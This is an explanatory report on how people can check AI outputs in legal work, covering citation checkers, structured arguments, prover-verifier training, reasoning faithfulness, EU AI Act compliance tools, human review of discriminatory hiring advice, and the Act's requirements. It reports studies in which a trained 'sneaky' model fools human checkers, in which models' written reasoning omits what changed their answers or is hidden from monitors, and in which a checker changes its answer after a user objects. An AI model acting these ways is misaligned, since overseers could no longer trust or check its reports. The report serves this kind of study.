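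Paraphrasing also lets writers evade a check that only tests quotations. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed invented quotation marks from a brief but left the false statements of law in place. Such a check would have passed the edited brief. The check therefore has to require a quotation for each claim and flag any claim without one.

Liu and colleagues tested whether a second model could do the checking. They used 1,300 excerpts, mostly from real appeal briefs into which they had inserted errors. GPT-5, with access to search tools, found 84.4% of the errors. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented rulings, but only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because page numbers are hard to obtain without a subscription.

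False alarms were a bigger problem. The model's F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, was 55%. Together with the 84.4%, this implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were wrong. A few of those warnings may have caught real mistakes by the original lawyers, since the same tool found several in other briefs that predate language models. But about a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error, and the share of false alarms would be higher where errors are rarer. A law clerk can use such a tool to decide where to look first, but still needs to verify its warnings and check the citations it doesn't flag.

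Quotations cannot show what a text leaves out, and for a judge, a missing exception can matter more than a misquoted rule. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats finding omissions as a separate task. It assumes that models will keep making mistakes and tries to show the reader omissions as well as unsupported claims.

### Arguments that can be attacked one at a time

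A structured argument has a visible place for exceptions. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) starts from a scheme by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin that separates the claim from the facts behind it, the rule that connects them, the legal authority for that rule, the degree of confidence, and the exceptions. A fluent paragraph doesn't separate these parts clearly, so a reader can accept the whole argument because one part is sound.

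A second step records which arguments attack which. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to evaluate the result. In its simplest form it has two rules:

- Accept an argument if you have rejected every argument that attacks it, or if nothing attacks it.
- Reject an argument if you have accepted at least one argument that attacks it.

Here is the benefit case in this form, assuming that the regulation does exclude one-off payments.

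| | Claim | Rule | Evidence | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Her income was too high | Income must be below 1,500 euros | Payroll return: 1,640 euros in March | |
| B | Only 1,440 euros count | One-off payments are excluded | March payslip: 200-euro bonus | A |
| C | The bonus was not one-off | A payment made every quarter is regular | December payslip: same bonus | B |
| D | The December payslip isn't hers | Evidence must concern the applicant | Different staff number | C |

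With A alone, the official accepts it and refuses the benefit. Once B is added, she accepts B and rejects A, because nothing attacks B. C defeats B, so she refuses the benefit again. D then defeats C, so she again accepts B and rejects A. She can't refuse on income, but she still has to check residence before paying.

The official can verify each row separately, and the applicant knows which one to dispute. She can send one payslip with her staff number on it instead of having to dispute the whole decision.

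Sometimes the rules leave a question open. In one of Prajescu and Confalonieri's examples, a driver has hit a child who crossed on a red light. The driver argues that he reacted as well as he could, the child's side argues that he was distracted, and each argument attacks the other. Prajescu and Confalonieri declare the child's side the winner because its set of arguments is larger, but Dung's method doesn't choose between sets by size. It leaves two consistent sets, one in which the driver was distracted and one in which he wasn't, and he is at fault only in the first. This result is also more useful because it shows the court which fact to investigate, whereas counting arguments would reward whoever files the most.

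More elaborate versions attach a value, such as fairness or customer protection, to each argument. Which attacks succeed then depends on how the court ranks those values. Someone still has to choose and defend that ranking.

The main weakness is that a language model can fill in the table as fluently as it writes a paragraph, even when it invents a payslip for the evidence column or leaves out row B. The structure makes a missing exception easier to notice for someone who knows it exists. The table therefore works best with linked quotations and a fixed list of the statute's exceptions that the model must address one by one. Prajescu and Confalonieri list tests in real courts as future work, so the case for the method rests more on its logic than on evidence that it helps judges decide better.

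### Training a model to be easier to check

Both methods impose a form on the text from outside. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI instead tried to train the model itself to write text that is easy to check. They used grade-school maths problems with known answers.

A large model, the *prover*, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*, estimated whether each was correct. The prover earned a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, and the cycle repeated. The aim was to teach the verifier to spot tricks, so that the helpful prover would have to write solutions that a weaker reader can follow.

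The goal has a precise form. Let *v*(*x*, *z*) be the verifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, that solution *z* to problem *x* is correct. The prover is checkable if some verifier meets two conditions:

- **Completeness:** *v* = 1 whenever the prover's solution is correct.
- **Soundness:** *v* = 0 for every wrong solution, however persuasive.

People also judged the solutions under time pressure. As training went on, they judged the helpful solutions more accurately but the sneaky ones less accurately, because the model also got better at fooling them. Training only for correct answers had made solutions harder to check, and people made nearly twice as many errors on them.

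Training the model to be checkable also made it less accurate, a loss known as the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the checkable model scored 60% on the maths test, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct.

Kim and Lee tried to make solutions easier to check without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They trained one, the solver, only to answer correctly. The other, the translator, rewrites each solution so that it is easy to check, while keeping the answer. In their experiment with small, older models, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions 56.9%. Their version of the 2024 method reached only 22.3%, though they acknowledge that this may also be because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translations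 easier to check.

They call the translator "faithful" because its answer matched the solver's in 99.8% of test cases. This is much weaker than faithfulness in an explanation, because the translator may write a good argument that the solver never used. As with the benefit refusal, such an argument can settle whether the income condition was met, but it can't settle a suspicion of discrimination.

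Moving the method from maths to law raises two further difficulties. The training needs cases with known right answers, and lawyers often disagree about what the right answer is. The method also relies on a reader who checks competently, which a tired judge may not do when the draft is persuasive. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person may get a check wrong even when it is prescribed step by step, and that an honest model may fail to answer a legitimate question adequately.

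### What written reasoning shows about an answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may not reflect how they reached the answer. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) describes Brazil's INACIA system, which uses a language model to sort cases by whether they have a basis in law and instructs it to give specific reasons. Those reasons may be sound even if they did not cause the model to sort a case as it did. Metikoš and van Domselaar warn that people who receive unfaithful explanations can waste their challenge on factors that barely affected the decision.

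*The impact of data-driven legal technologies* (McBride, about 2023) argues that neither step-by-step text nor a correct answer is evidence that a model has reasoned at all. Models have become far more capable since then, and it is now harder to say whether they reason. But McBride's narrower point, that the form of a text can't establish the process behind it, doesn't depend on whether they do.

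Experiments show that a language model's written reasoning can leave out something that changed its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

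In legal drafting, the request itself can act as a hint. If a prosecutor asks a model to draft an order denying a new trial, the model will produce reasons for denying it, but those reasons won't mention that the request determined the result.

Written reasoning is also less informative in newer models. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026), found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, the text it does write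 may have little to do with the solution.

Written reasoning is still useful because any mention of the applicant's nationality gives the official something to investigate, and the institute says other methods can't yet fully replace it. But the absence of any mention proves very little. To find out whether nationality mattered, someone has to change it in the file and run the model again, as a judge could do with a credit score. The same model may answer the same question differently each time, so the tester has to run each version many times and compare how often each ends in a refusal.

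None of this is necessary for most of the order in Payne's case. The argument that legal reasons are enough, whatever produced them, works well when anyone can look up the cases, provided somebody does.

### When the output is itself a legal conclusion

Some tools go beyond drafting and give the user the legal answer. Companies can use free online compliance checkers to find out which duties they have under the EU's AI Act, and one of these checkers had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined twelve of them in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. Only two use AI. Eight are questionnaires with rules that people wrote, and two analyse documents or test results.

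Simple tools like the questionnaires can also be hard to check. Tao and colleagues ran six invented AI systems through all eight questionnaires and collected 48 reports. Each one gave a risk level and some obligations, but only five of the questionnaires gave any legal justification, four determined the respondent's role, such as developer or user of the system, and two determined what kind of product the respondent had described. A company could therefore learn that its system was "high-risk" without learning which facts or conditions led to that result.

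The wording also made the reports harder to check. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Some doubt is unavoidable, because the law depends on details that the checker doesn't know, but the reports often failed to separate a missing fact from a real uncertainty in the law. Tao and colleagues suggest that a report should state the current conclusion, name the unresolved fact, and explain how the answer would change once the user supplies it. This gives the user a counterfactual explanation they can act on right away.

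Small differences in a question could also change the result. The TÜV Risk Navigator had a question about "real-time biometric identification" and classed any system with it as prohibited. Another checker's question, about remote identification in public places for law enforcement, was much closer to the legal condition and showed users which facts matter. None of the twelve tools visibly tested whether the user's answers were complete or consistent.

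The conversational checkers covered more of the law but were less stable. One checker classed a system as prohibited when the checker ran on GPT-4o and, correctly, as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, a checker changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. An assessor who receives only the final answer can't tell how many times someone pushed for it. Tao and colleagues want checkers to save the facts entered, the assumptions and the steps that led to the result, so that others can replay an assessment.

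They did not calculate how often the checkers were right, because many answers depend on details and exceptions. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how often language models are right by comparing their judgments with people's. A model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, some with hidden violations. Three legal experts scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 for the probability that the system complied with one article of the AI Act, and ten language models did the same.

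The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median score on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Others were too lenient, which is the more dangerous error when a company wants to hear that it complies. OpenAI's o3 mini scored 54.2% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and only 1.7% lower. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh reduced its leniency but made its scores less accurate in other respects.

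The experts agreed only moderately, at 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For one credit-scoring system, they gave scores of 1, 5 and 5. The median hides that disagreement, so a model's matching it doesn't show that the score is legally correct. The experts and the models also wrote justifications for their scores, but Marino and colleagues compared only the scores. A compliance officer needs the justifications to defend a conclusion to a regulator.

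## Whether human reviewers notice unlawful discrimination

A compliance officer can't look up whether a hiring or lending decision is discriminatory the way they can look up a citation. EU law often expects a human reviewer to notice discrimination. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested how well professionals do this. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports how 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants, some with AI advice and some without.

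The experiment mainly concerned *direct discrimination*, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex. This should be the easier form to notice, because the characteristic itself is one of the reasons for the decision.

### Advice with the bias in plain view

Gaudeul and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. In the hiring task, applicants added up groups of four numbers for five minutes. In the lending task, they received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay. Each professional then saw twelve pairs of applicants and picked one from each. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and bankers earned more if the borrower had repaid more.

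Of the professionals, 460 decided without AI. Another 474 had a "fair" AI, which predicted performance from age, education, income and interview score. The remaining 477 had a discriminatory AI, which also used sex and nationality and favoured men and Germans. Both versions graded each characteristic and gave an overall grade. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, includes this example from the discriminatory version:

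| | Applicant A | Grade | Applicant B | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Male | ++ | Female | −− |
| Age | 18–34 | + | 35–54 | = |
| Nationality | German | + | Italian | − |
| Education | Middle | = | Low | = |
| Income | High | ++ | High | ++ |
| Interview | Low | − | Low | − |
| **Overall** | | **+** | | **−** |

Gaudeul and colleagues also told the professionals which version of the AI they had, and warned those with the discriminatory version that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Few real tools are likely to come with such an open warning about bias.

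### How far the professionals followed the advice

The professionals chose the applicant the AI graded higher only about 55% of the time, even when the two grades were two levels apart. They followed both versions of the AI equally often, although Gaudeul and colleagues had expected them to follow the fair one more. Despite the warning, they also rated the two versions as equally fair afterwards. Professionals who said they had relied on the AI did not follow it more than the others did.

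The conference paper calls this *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give a better result. It is not automation bias in the usual sense. Recruiters with the discriminatory AI hired people who had solved 60 sums on average. If they had always followed its advice, that average would have been 65. The real benefit of following it was probably smaller, because the AI had learned from the same 528 applicants.

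Other experiments have found much more reliance on AI. In one cited by *BiasLab* (2026), people advised by a race-biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose equally across groups. With results as far apart as 55% and 90%, a single general figure for over-reliance makes little sense.

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often rejected the AI's advice, but it still shifted their choices. Without AI, they tended to favour women over men and Germans over Italians. With the discriminatory AI, male professionals switched to favouring men. Italian professionals, who had shown no preference by nationality, moved further towards German applicants than German professionals did. With the fair AI, male professionals treated both sexes about equally, but German professionals still favoured Germans.

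In their summary, Gaudeul and colleagues say the discriminatory AI led to a bias against women, but their detailed results show that bias only among male professionals. Across all participants, the AI's preference for men partly offset the professionals' own preference for women, so an auditor who looked only at overall hiring rates could have wrongly concluded that human review was correcting the AI.

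A fair AI could in theory help a prejudiced recruiter discriminate more effectively. Suppose that a woman would score 7 on the job and a man 6, and that the recruiter hires the man unless the woman is at least 2 points better. Accurate predictions would lead the recruiter to hire the man, whereas a recruiter without them might misjudge the two as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. Gaudeul and colleagues looked for this effect and didn't find it. Professionals who had stated a preference for one sex or nationality acted on it about as much with AI as without.

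### What the professionals said about overriding

Gaudeul and colleagues then interviewed 13 of the participants. Most did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI. The interviewees generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. One said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some were willing to accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted company strategy.

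Participants wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Many thought they judged individual circumstances and "soft" qualities better than software could. They may be right, but Gaudeul and colleagues point out that interviews, which participants relied on for these impressions, also leave a lot of room for bias.

Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but they suggest why a warning might have little effect. A recruiter who learns that the AI favours men still has to decide whether the employer would want the advice overruled, and how much to correct it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that organisations should review overrides and monitor the final decisions for bias, instead of relying on each reviewer to catch it.

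### A neutral input that carries information about sex

Gaudeul and colleagues first tried to build the fair AI with software that adjusts the training data to protect sex and nationality. When the software failed to protect both at once, they removed the two inputs. Experts at a later workshop questioned whether leaving out protected characteristics guarantees fairness. Income, for example, stayed in the model and could act as a proxy for sex wherever men earn more.

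A proxy can lead to *indirect discrimination*. In EU law, this happens when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one sex, for example, at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation cannot justify the rule as an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The disadvantage doesn't have to be intentional. Indirect discrimination isn't always easy to distinguish from direct discrimination. Rejecting a woman because she is pregnant, for instance, is direct discrimination even if the employer never mentions her sex.

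Career breaks are a less clear-cut case. Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply to a company, and 40% of the women and 10% of the men have taken a career break. The company's software isn't given the applicants' sex. It recommends half of the applicants without a break and a tenth of those with one.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a break | 200 | 50 |
| Recommended (10%) | 20 | 5 |
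| Applicants without a break | 300 | 450 |
| Recommended (50%) | 150 | 225 |
| **All recommended** | **170 of 500 (34%)** | **230 of 500 (46%)** |

Half of all applicants are women, but women make up 80% of those with a break (200 of 250). The software therefore has a good deal of information about applicants' sex, even though the company withheld it.

### Why a reviewer can miss it

Suppose a recruiter reviews the file of a woman the software has rejected. A feature attribution shows that her career break lowered her score more than any other factor. A counterfactual explanation shows that she would have passed without it. Both explanations are faithful, and the recruiter may find them reasonable.

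Changing the sex recorded in her file to test for direct discrimination would make no difference, because the software doesn't use that field. A man with the same career history would have had the same chance. The difference between 34% and 46% exists only because more women than men have taken a break, and nothing in her file shows that.

Even if the recruiter sees more files, they may still not notice the discrimination. In about 37% of randomly chosen batches of ten women and ten men, the software will recommend at least as many women as men. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment each saw only twelve pairs. Gaudeul and colleagues could measure the effect on discrimination because they pooled almost 17,000 choices.

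To investigate indirect discrimination, the company needs figures like these:

| Question | Figures needed | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sex do worse? | Recommendation rate for each sex | 34% and 46% |
| Could it be chance? | Number of applicants | 500 of each sex, so very unlikely |
| Which input accounts for the gap? | Rates for each sex, with and without a break | Equal within each group, so the break does |
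| Can the company justify using it? | Job performance after a break, and results of other selection methods | Unknown |

Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives 0.74. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) note in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* that US anti-discrimination law treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The practice may still be lawful if the employer has a good justification. As in passenger screening, deleting the data on protected characteristics makes this check impossible.

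EU law is less tied to such thresholds. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), it has so far relied less on statistics and more on context and judicial intuition. The paper argues that a human overseer has to apply non-discrimination law and is not bound by the supplier's statistical definition of fairness. A recruiter therefore can't rely solely on a supplier's statement that the software "passed its fairness test". But without any group figures, the recruiter would have to guess whether career breaks put women at a disadvantage among this company's applicants.

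Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, propose a way to detect proxies in a single decision. Their method uses background knowledge about how inputs relate to protected characteristics, and compares people from different groups who have the same aptitude for the task. With this method, the recruiter could see a warning beside the career break. But someone would first have to supply the link between career breaks and sex from data about groups, and decide what counts as equal aptitude. Sonna and Grastien demonstrated the method on examples from a German credit dataset, so their results don't show whether reviewers would act on the warning.

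### Do explanations help people correct unfair advice?

Early results were discouraging. Goyal and colleagues describe a study by Schoeffer and colleagues in which explanations that highlighted protected characteristics made people see an AI as less fair. People who saw it as less fair overrode it more, even when this made the results less fair. Goyal and colleagues also describe a study by Wang and colleagues in which explanations led people to make more unfair decisions even after the AI's advice was no longer available.

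Goyal and colleagues tested direct bias and proxies separately. They asked 350 members of the US public to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. They took the applicants from real loan records, added an invented sex and university to each, and showed each participant only one of these two details. A women's college served as the proxy for sex. The AI predicted timely repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women.

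Some participants also saw a chart of how much each input had influenced the prediction. They were more likely to recognise that the AI was unfair when the chart included sex, but not when it included the university. In both cases, seeing the chart led them to accept fewer women than participants who did not see one. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts may have helped people rationalise the unfair predictions.

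After participants had judged ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told them that the AI had failed the 80% test. Some participants could see applicants' universities, and some of these were also told which universities were associated with women. Participants then judged ten more applicants. In the university version, participants who received both disclosures along with explanations became more aware of the unfairness and accepted more women, which made their decisions fairer. Those who received both disclosures without explanations also became more aware of it, but their decisions did not become significantly fairer.

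This is the most useful positive result for designing a review screen. A group figure shows the reviewer that there is a problem, and the explanation shows which files it affects. In the career-break example, the screen could state three facts that are much less useful separately: the software recommends 34% of women and 46% of men, 80% of applicants with a break are women, and the break lowered this applicant's score.

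A newer study is less encouraging than it seems. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 members of the US public to grant or deny parole. Everyone decided some cases alone, some with a simulated AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a simulated chart of the AI's ethnic bias. Daish and colleagues measured how much each person's decisions differed between ethnic groups and between the sexes, and found significantly smaller gaps when people had the recommendation and chart than when they decided alone. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

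But participants decided 8 cases alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart, and smaller samples produce larger gaps by chance. The last row of the table shows the average gap for someone who decides every case by tossing a coin.

| Average gap in parole denials (percentage points) | Alone, 8 cases | AI advice, 16 cases | AI advice and bias chart, 32 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between ethnic groups | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
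| Between the sexes | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Coin tosses | 27.3 | 19.6 | 14.0 |

Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the different numbers of cases. Even so, the ethnic gaps are almost exactly what coin tosses would produce. The gaps could have shrunk like this even if the chart had no effect, though this doesn't mean the participants were guessing. Repeating the study with the same number of cases in each condition would be a fairer test.

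*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which did not look at discrimination, found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including incorrect ones. Inconsistencies in an explanation could reduce reliance on incorrect answers. When answers came with clickable sources, people relied more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. This supports linking legal claims to their sources, but a source for the date of a career break would not reveal that the rule about breaks disadvantages women.

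### Would real reviewers do better?

Most participants in these studies had little at stake. Goyal and Daish and their colleagues recruited members of the public online, none of whom would have to defend a loan or parole decision in court. The Joint Research Centre recruited professionals, 44% of whom had more than five years' experience, but they were choosing strangers to do arithmetic for a few euros. Gaudeul and colleagues gave participants no training in discrimination law and excluded anyone who took more than 30 minutes over the hiring experiment or 44 minutes over the lending one.

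The way the professionals were paid also makes the result harder to interpret. They earned more by choosing better performers, and the discriminatory AI predicted performance better than the fair one, so some may have understood the warning and followed the advice for the money. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people may not correct a bias they know about than that they can't see one. A recruiter who might have to explain a rejection to a judge has a stronger reason to question the advice than these professionals did.

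But real reviewers may be just as rushed, as the lawyer in the *Mehrara* case suggested Canadian visa officers are. Responsibility can also make discrimination either less or more likely, since the professionals in the interviews felt responsible mainly to their employers. The 55% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a recruiter or bank official would follow such advice at work, and it would also be rash to assume that legal responsibility solves the problem.

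The objection has less force for indirect discrimination. Even a conscientious recruiter with a law degree and a whole day for each file can't tell from one woman's career break how the software treats the other 999 applicants. More time would help only if the recruiter used it to get figures on those applicants. The AI Act also addresses automation bias, but a reviewer who is fully aware of the danger of following a machine can still lack the relevant facts.

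Training could help reviewers use those facts. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) recommends that employers teach recruiters about known bias patterns, their legal responsibility, and when and how to override a recommendation. Goyal and colleagues' disclosures were a very short version of this training and improved decisions when participants also had explanations.

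The same paper recommends that employers set thresholds for suspending a system, arrange manual screening in the meantime, and re-evaluate past candidates if they discover bias. In the career-break example, a company using a threshold of 0.8 would suspend the software after the first 1,000 applicants. It could then reconsider the 225 people with a break whom the software had not recommended, 180 of them women. The company should also calculate the ratio for the recruiters' final decisions, because the recruiters may have corrected the software's bias or added their own.

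## What the EU AI Act requires of outputs

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, will eventually require EU employers to appoint people with the training and authority to overrule their hiring software. The Act sets the same set of requirements for very different designs, from scoring models to face recognition. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that suppliers outside the EU must also comply if they sell there.

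The requirements apply to *high-risk* systems. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including helping decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. An organisation can't avoid the requirements by having a person sign each decision. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the European Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification".

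The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, explains that the law is needed because people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, which can make it hard to assess whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged. This concern is partly about legality, but the four main articles on understanding outputs require something narrower.

### Who must understand what

The Act calls the company that develops a system the *provider* and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*.

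| Article | Who must understand | What they must understand | Must they check legality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The deployer | The output, and the system's purpose, accuracy and limits | No |
| 14 | The person overseeing the system | The output, the system's limits and the danger of automation bias | Only indirectly |
| 26 | The same person, whom the deployer appoints | Enough to oversee the system competently | No |
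| 86 | The person affected | The system's role in the decision, and the decision's main elements | No, but the explanation can help them challenge it |

Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where relevant, how well it works for particular groups of people.

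Suppose the instructions for the hypothetical benefits tool explain what a score of 0.83 means. An official who reads them can interpret the score correctly, so the provider can fairly claim to have met Article 13, even though the score doesn't show whether an applicant earns too much. A regulator could object that nobody can use such a score "appropriately" to refuse a benefit, but the provider could then describe the tool as a way to choose files for inspection.

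**Article 14** requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse a result. Oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Since non-discrimination is a fundamental right, overseers have a reason to look for discrimination, but the article doesn't require them to check each decision against, say, the benefits statute. Awareness may not help much either, since the discriminatory AI shifted professionals' choices even after researchers had warned them about it.

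The strictest rule in Article 14 concerns systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Two reviewers who each wrongly accept one false match in ten would both accept only one in a hundred if their errors were independent, but they probably aren't, because both reviewers see the same blurred picture. The reviewers also confirm only who the person is, not whether the police may stop them. EU or national law can waive the rule for police, border and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

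**Article 26** requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It doesn't mention legal training, and someone can understand error rates without knowing what indirect discrimination is. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. The Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract was still in court years later, so a company that kept its logs for only six months could have had none left for a judge to examine.

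**Article 86** gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III significantly affects them. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, as data protection law does for fully automated decisions, so it mainly matters for decisions that a person makes with the help of software. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision, which applicants in the Canadian visa cases could seldom find out.

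### What applies in December 2026

Articles 13, 14 and 26 were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few weeks before that date.

| Duty or power | Start date |
|---|---|
| Support for staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | February 2025, with weaker wording since July 2026 |
| Permission to use sensitive data to detect bias (Article 4a) | July 2026 |
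| Explanation of individual decisions (Article 86) | August 2026 on paper, practical effect unclear |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26 for the uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26 for AI in the products in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Many systems will have longer to comply. If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once someone significantly changes its design. The provider can keep selling new copies of the same system. A hiring program that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay in use for years without meeting Article 13. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

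It is less clear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. The Omnibus did not postpone it, so it took effect in August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems also seems to cover everything now in use. A rejected job applicant could argue that legislators would have listed Article 86 among the postponed provisions if they had wanted to delay it, but an employer's argument that it doesn't apply yet seems stronger for now.

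The duty that clearly applies today is weak. Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must "take measures to support" AI literacy but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

Two other provisions may help people who check for discrimination. Article 4a lets providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when they can't detect or correct bias any other way. They must follow strict safeguards, and the article doesn't require deployers to look for bias. Article 77 lets equality bodies and other authorities that check compliance with fundamental rights law obtain documents that companies produce under the Act. But providers don't have to write the most useful of these documents, which explain how a high-risk system works, until December 2027.

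### Missing standards and guidelines

Technical standards should eventually turn the Act's articles into specifications that developers can implement. A provider that follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management in companies that provide AI, came out that month. The rest, including any on transparency or human oversight, were still in development. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported on 27 November that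 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had asked for more openness in how the standards are made.

The Commission's guidelines are late too. In May 2026, it published a draft on which systems count as high-risk, and in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, Secure Privacy expects the final version by the end of the year. The draft doesn't cover what such systems must do. According to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a December 2025 notice, the Commission planned to issue separate guidelines in 2026 on the high-risk requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers. Neither appears to be out yet.

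The Commission is also collecting comments on a template for *fundamental rights impact assessments* (European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Public bodies and some companies will have to complete an assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment is closer to a legality check than the requirements of Articles 13 and 14 are, but it covers the planned use of a system, not a particular decision.

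### Software that only carries out written rules

The four articles name no technology, so they apply equally to a neural network and a simple statistical model, provided the software counts as AI. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the law, excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that not every automated decision-making system is covered.

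Whether the Act covers the invented credit agency's scorecard can depend, oddly, on how the agency chose its numbers. The scorecard gives applicants 2 points for each year at their current address. The Act probably covers it if a program worked out the 2 from records of past defaults, but probably doesn't if staff picked the number because it seemed sensible. In either case, the applicant gets 52 points and the judge who hears her complaint has to check the same things.

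One defence of the exclusion is that legislators wanted to address risks specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour. Written rules are predictable, and people can read them. If a company replaces a neural network with a page of rules to escape the Act, officials may even be better off. Other laws still apply, including the right to an explanation under data protection law.

Yet people can write rules that nobody outside can check. The Dutch nitrogen calculator probably falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system, but its assumptions had no traceable basis, a problem Article 13 might have helped to expose. A handwritten rule can also contain a proxy for ethnic origin. The definition can therefore exclude software that is hard to assess, because it depends on how people made the software rather than on what an assessor can find out about it.

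### Systems for military use

Article 2(3) excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A member state's army could use a tool like Lavender or Maven without complying with any of the four articles. The recitals justify the exclusion mainly on the grounds that national security is the responsibility of each member state and that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI.

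International law requires military officers to verify targets, but it does not specify what their software must show them. If a police force bought the same data-fusion display to look for suspects, Articles 13 and 14 could apply to it from December 2027, and police officers planning an arrest might then be entitled to a more legible display than military officers planning an air strike.

Unlike the exclusion for written rules, this one depends on what people use the software for. The Act can therefore treat all designs alike and still leave out the decisions with the most serious consequences.

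### Rating explanation methods against the Act

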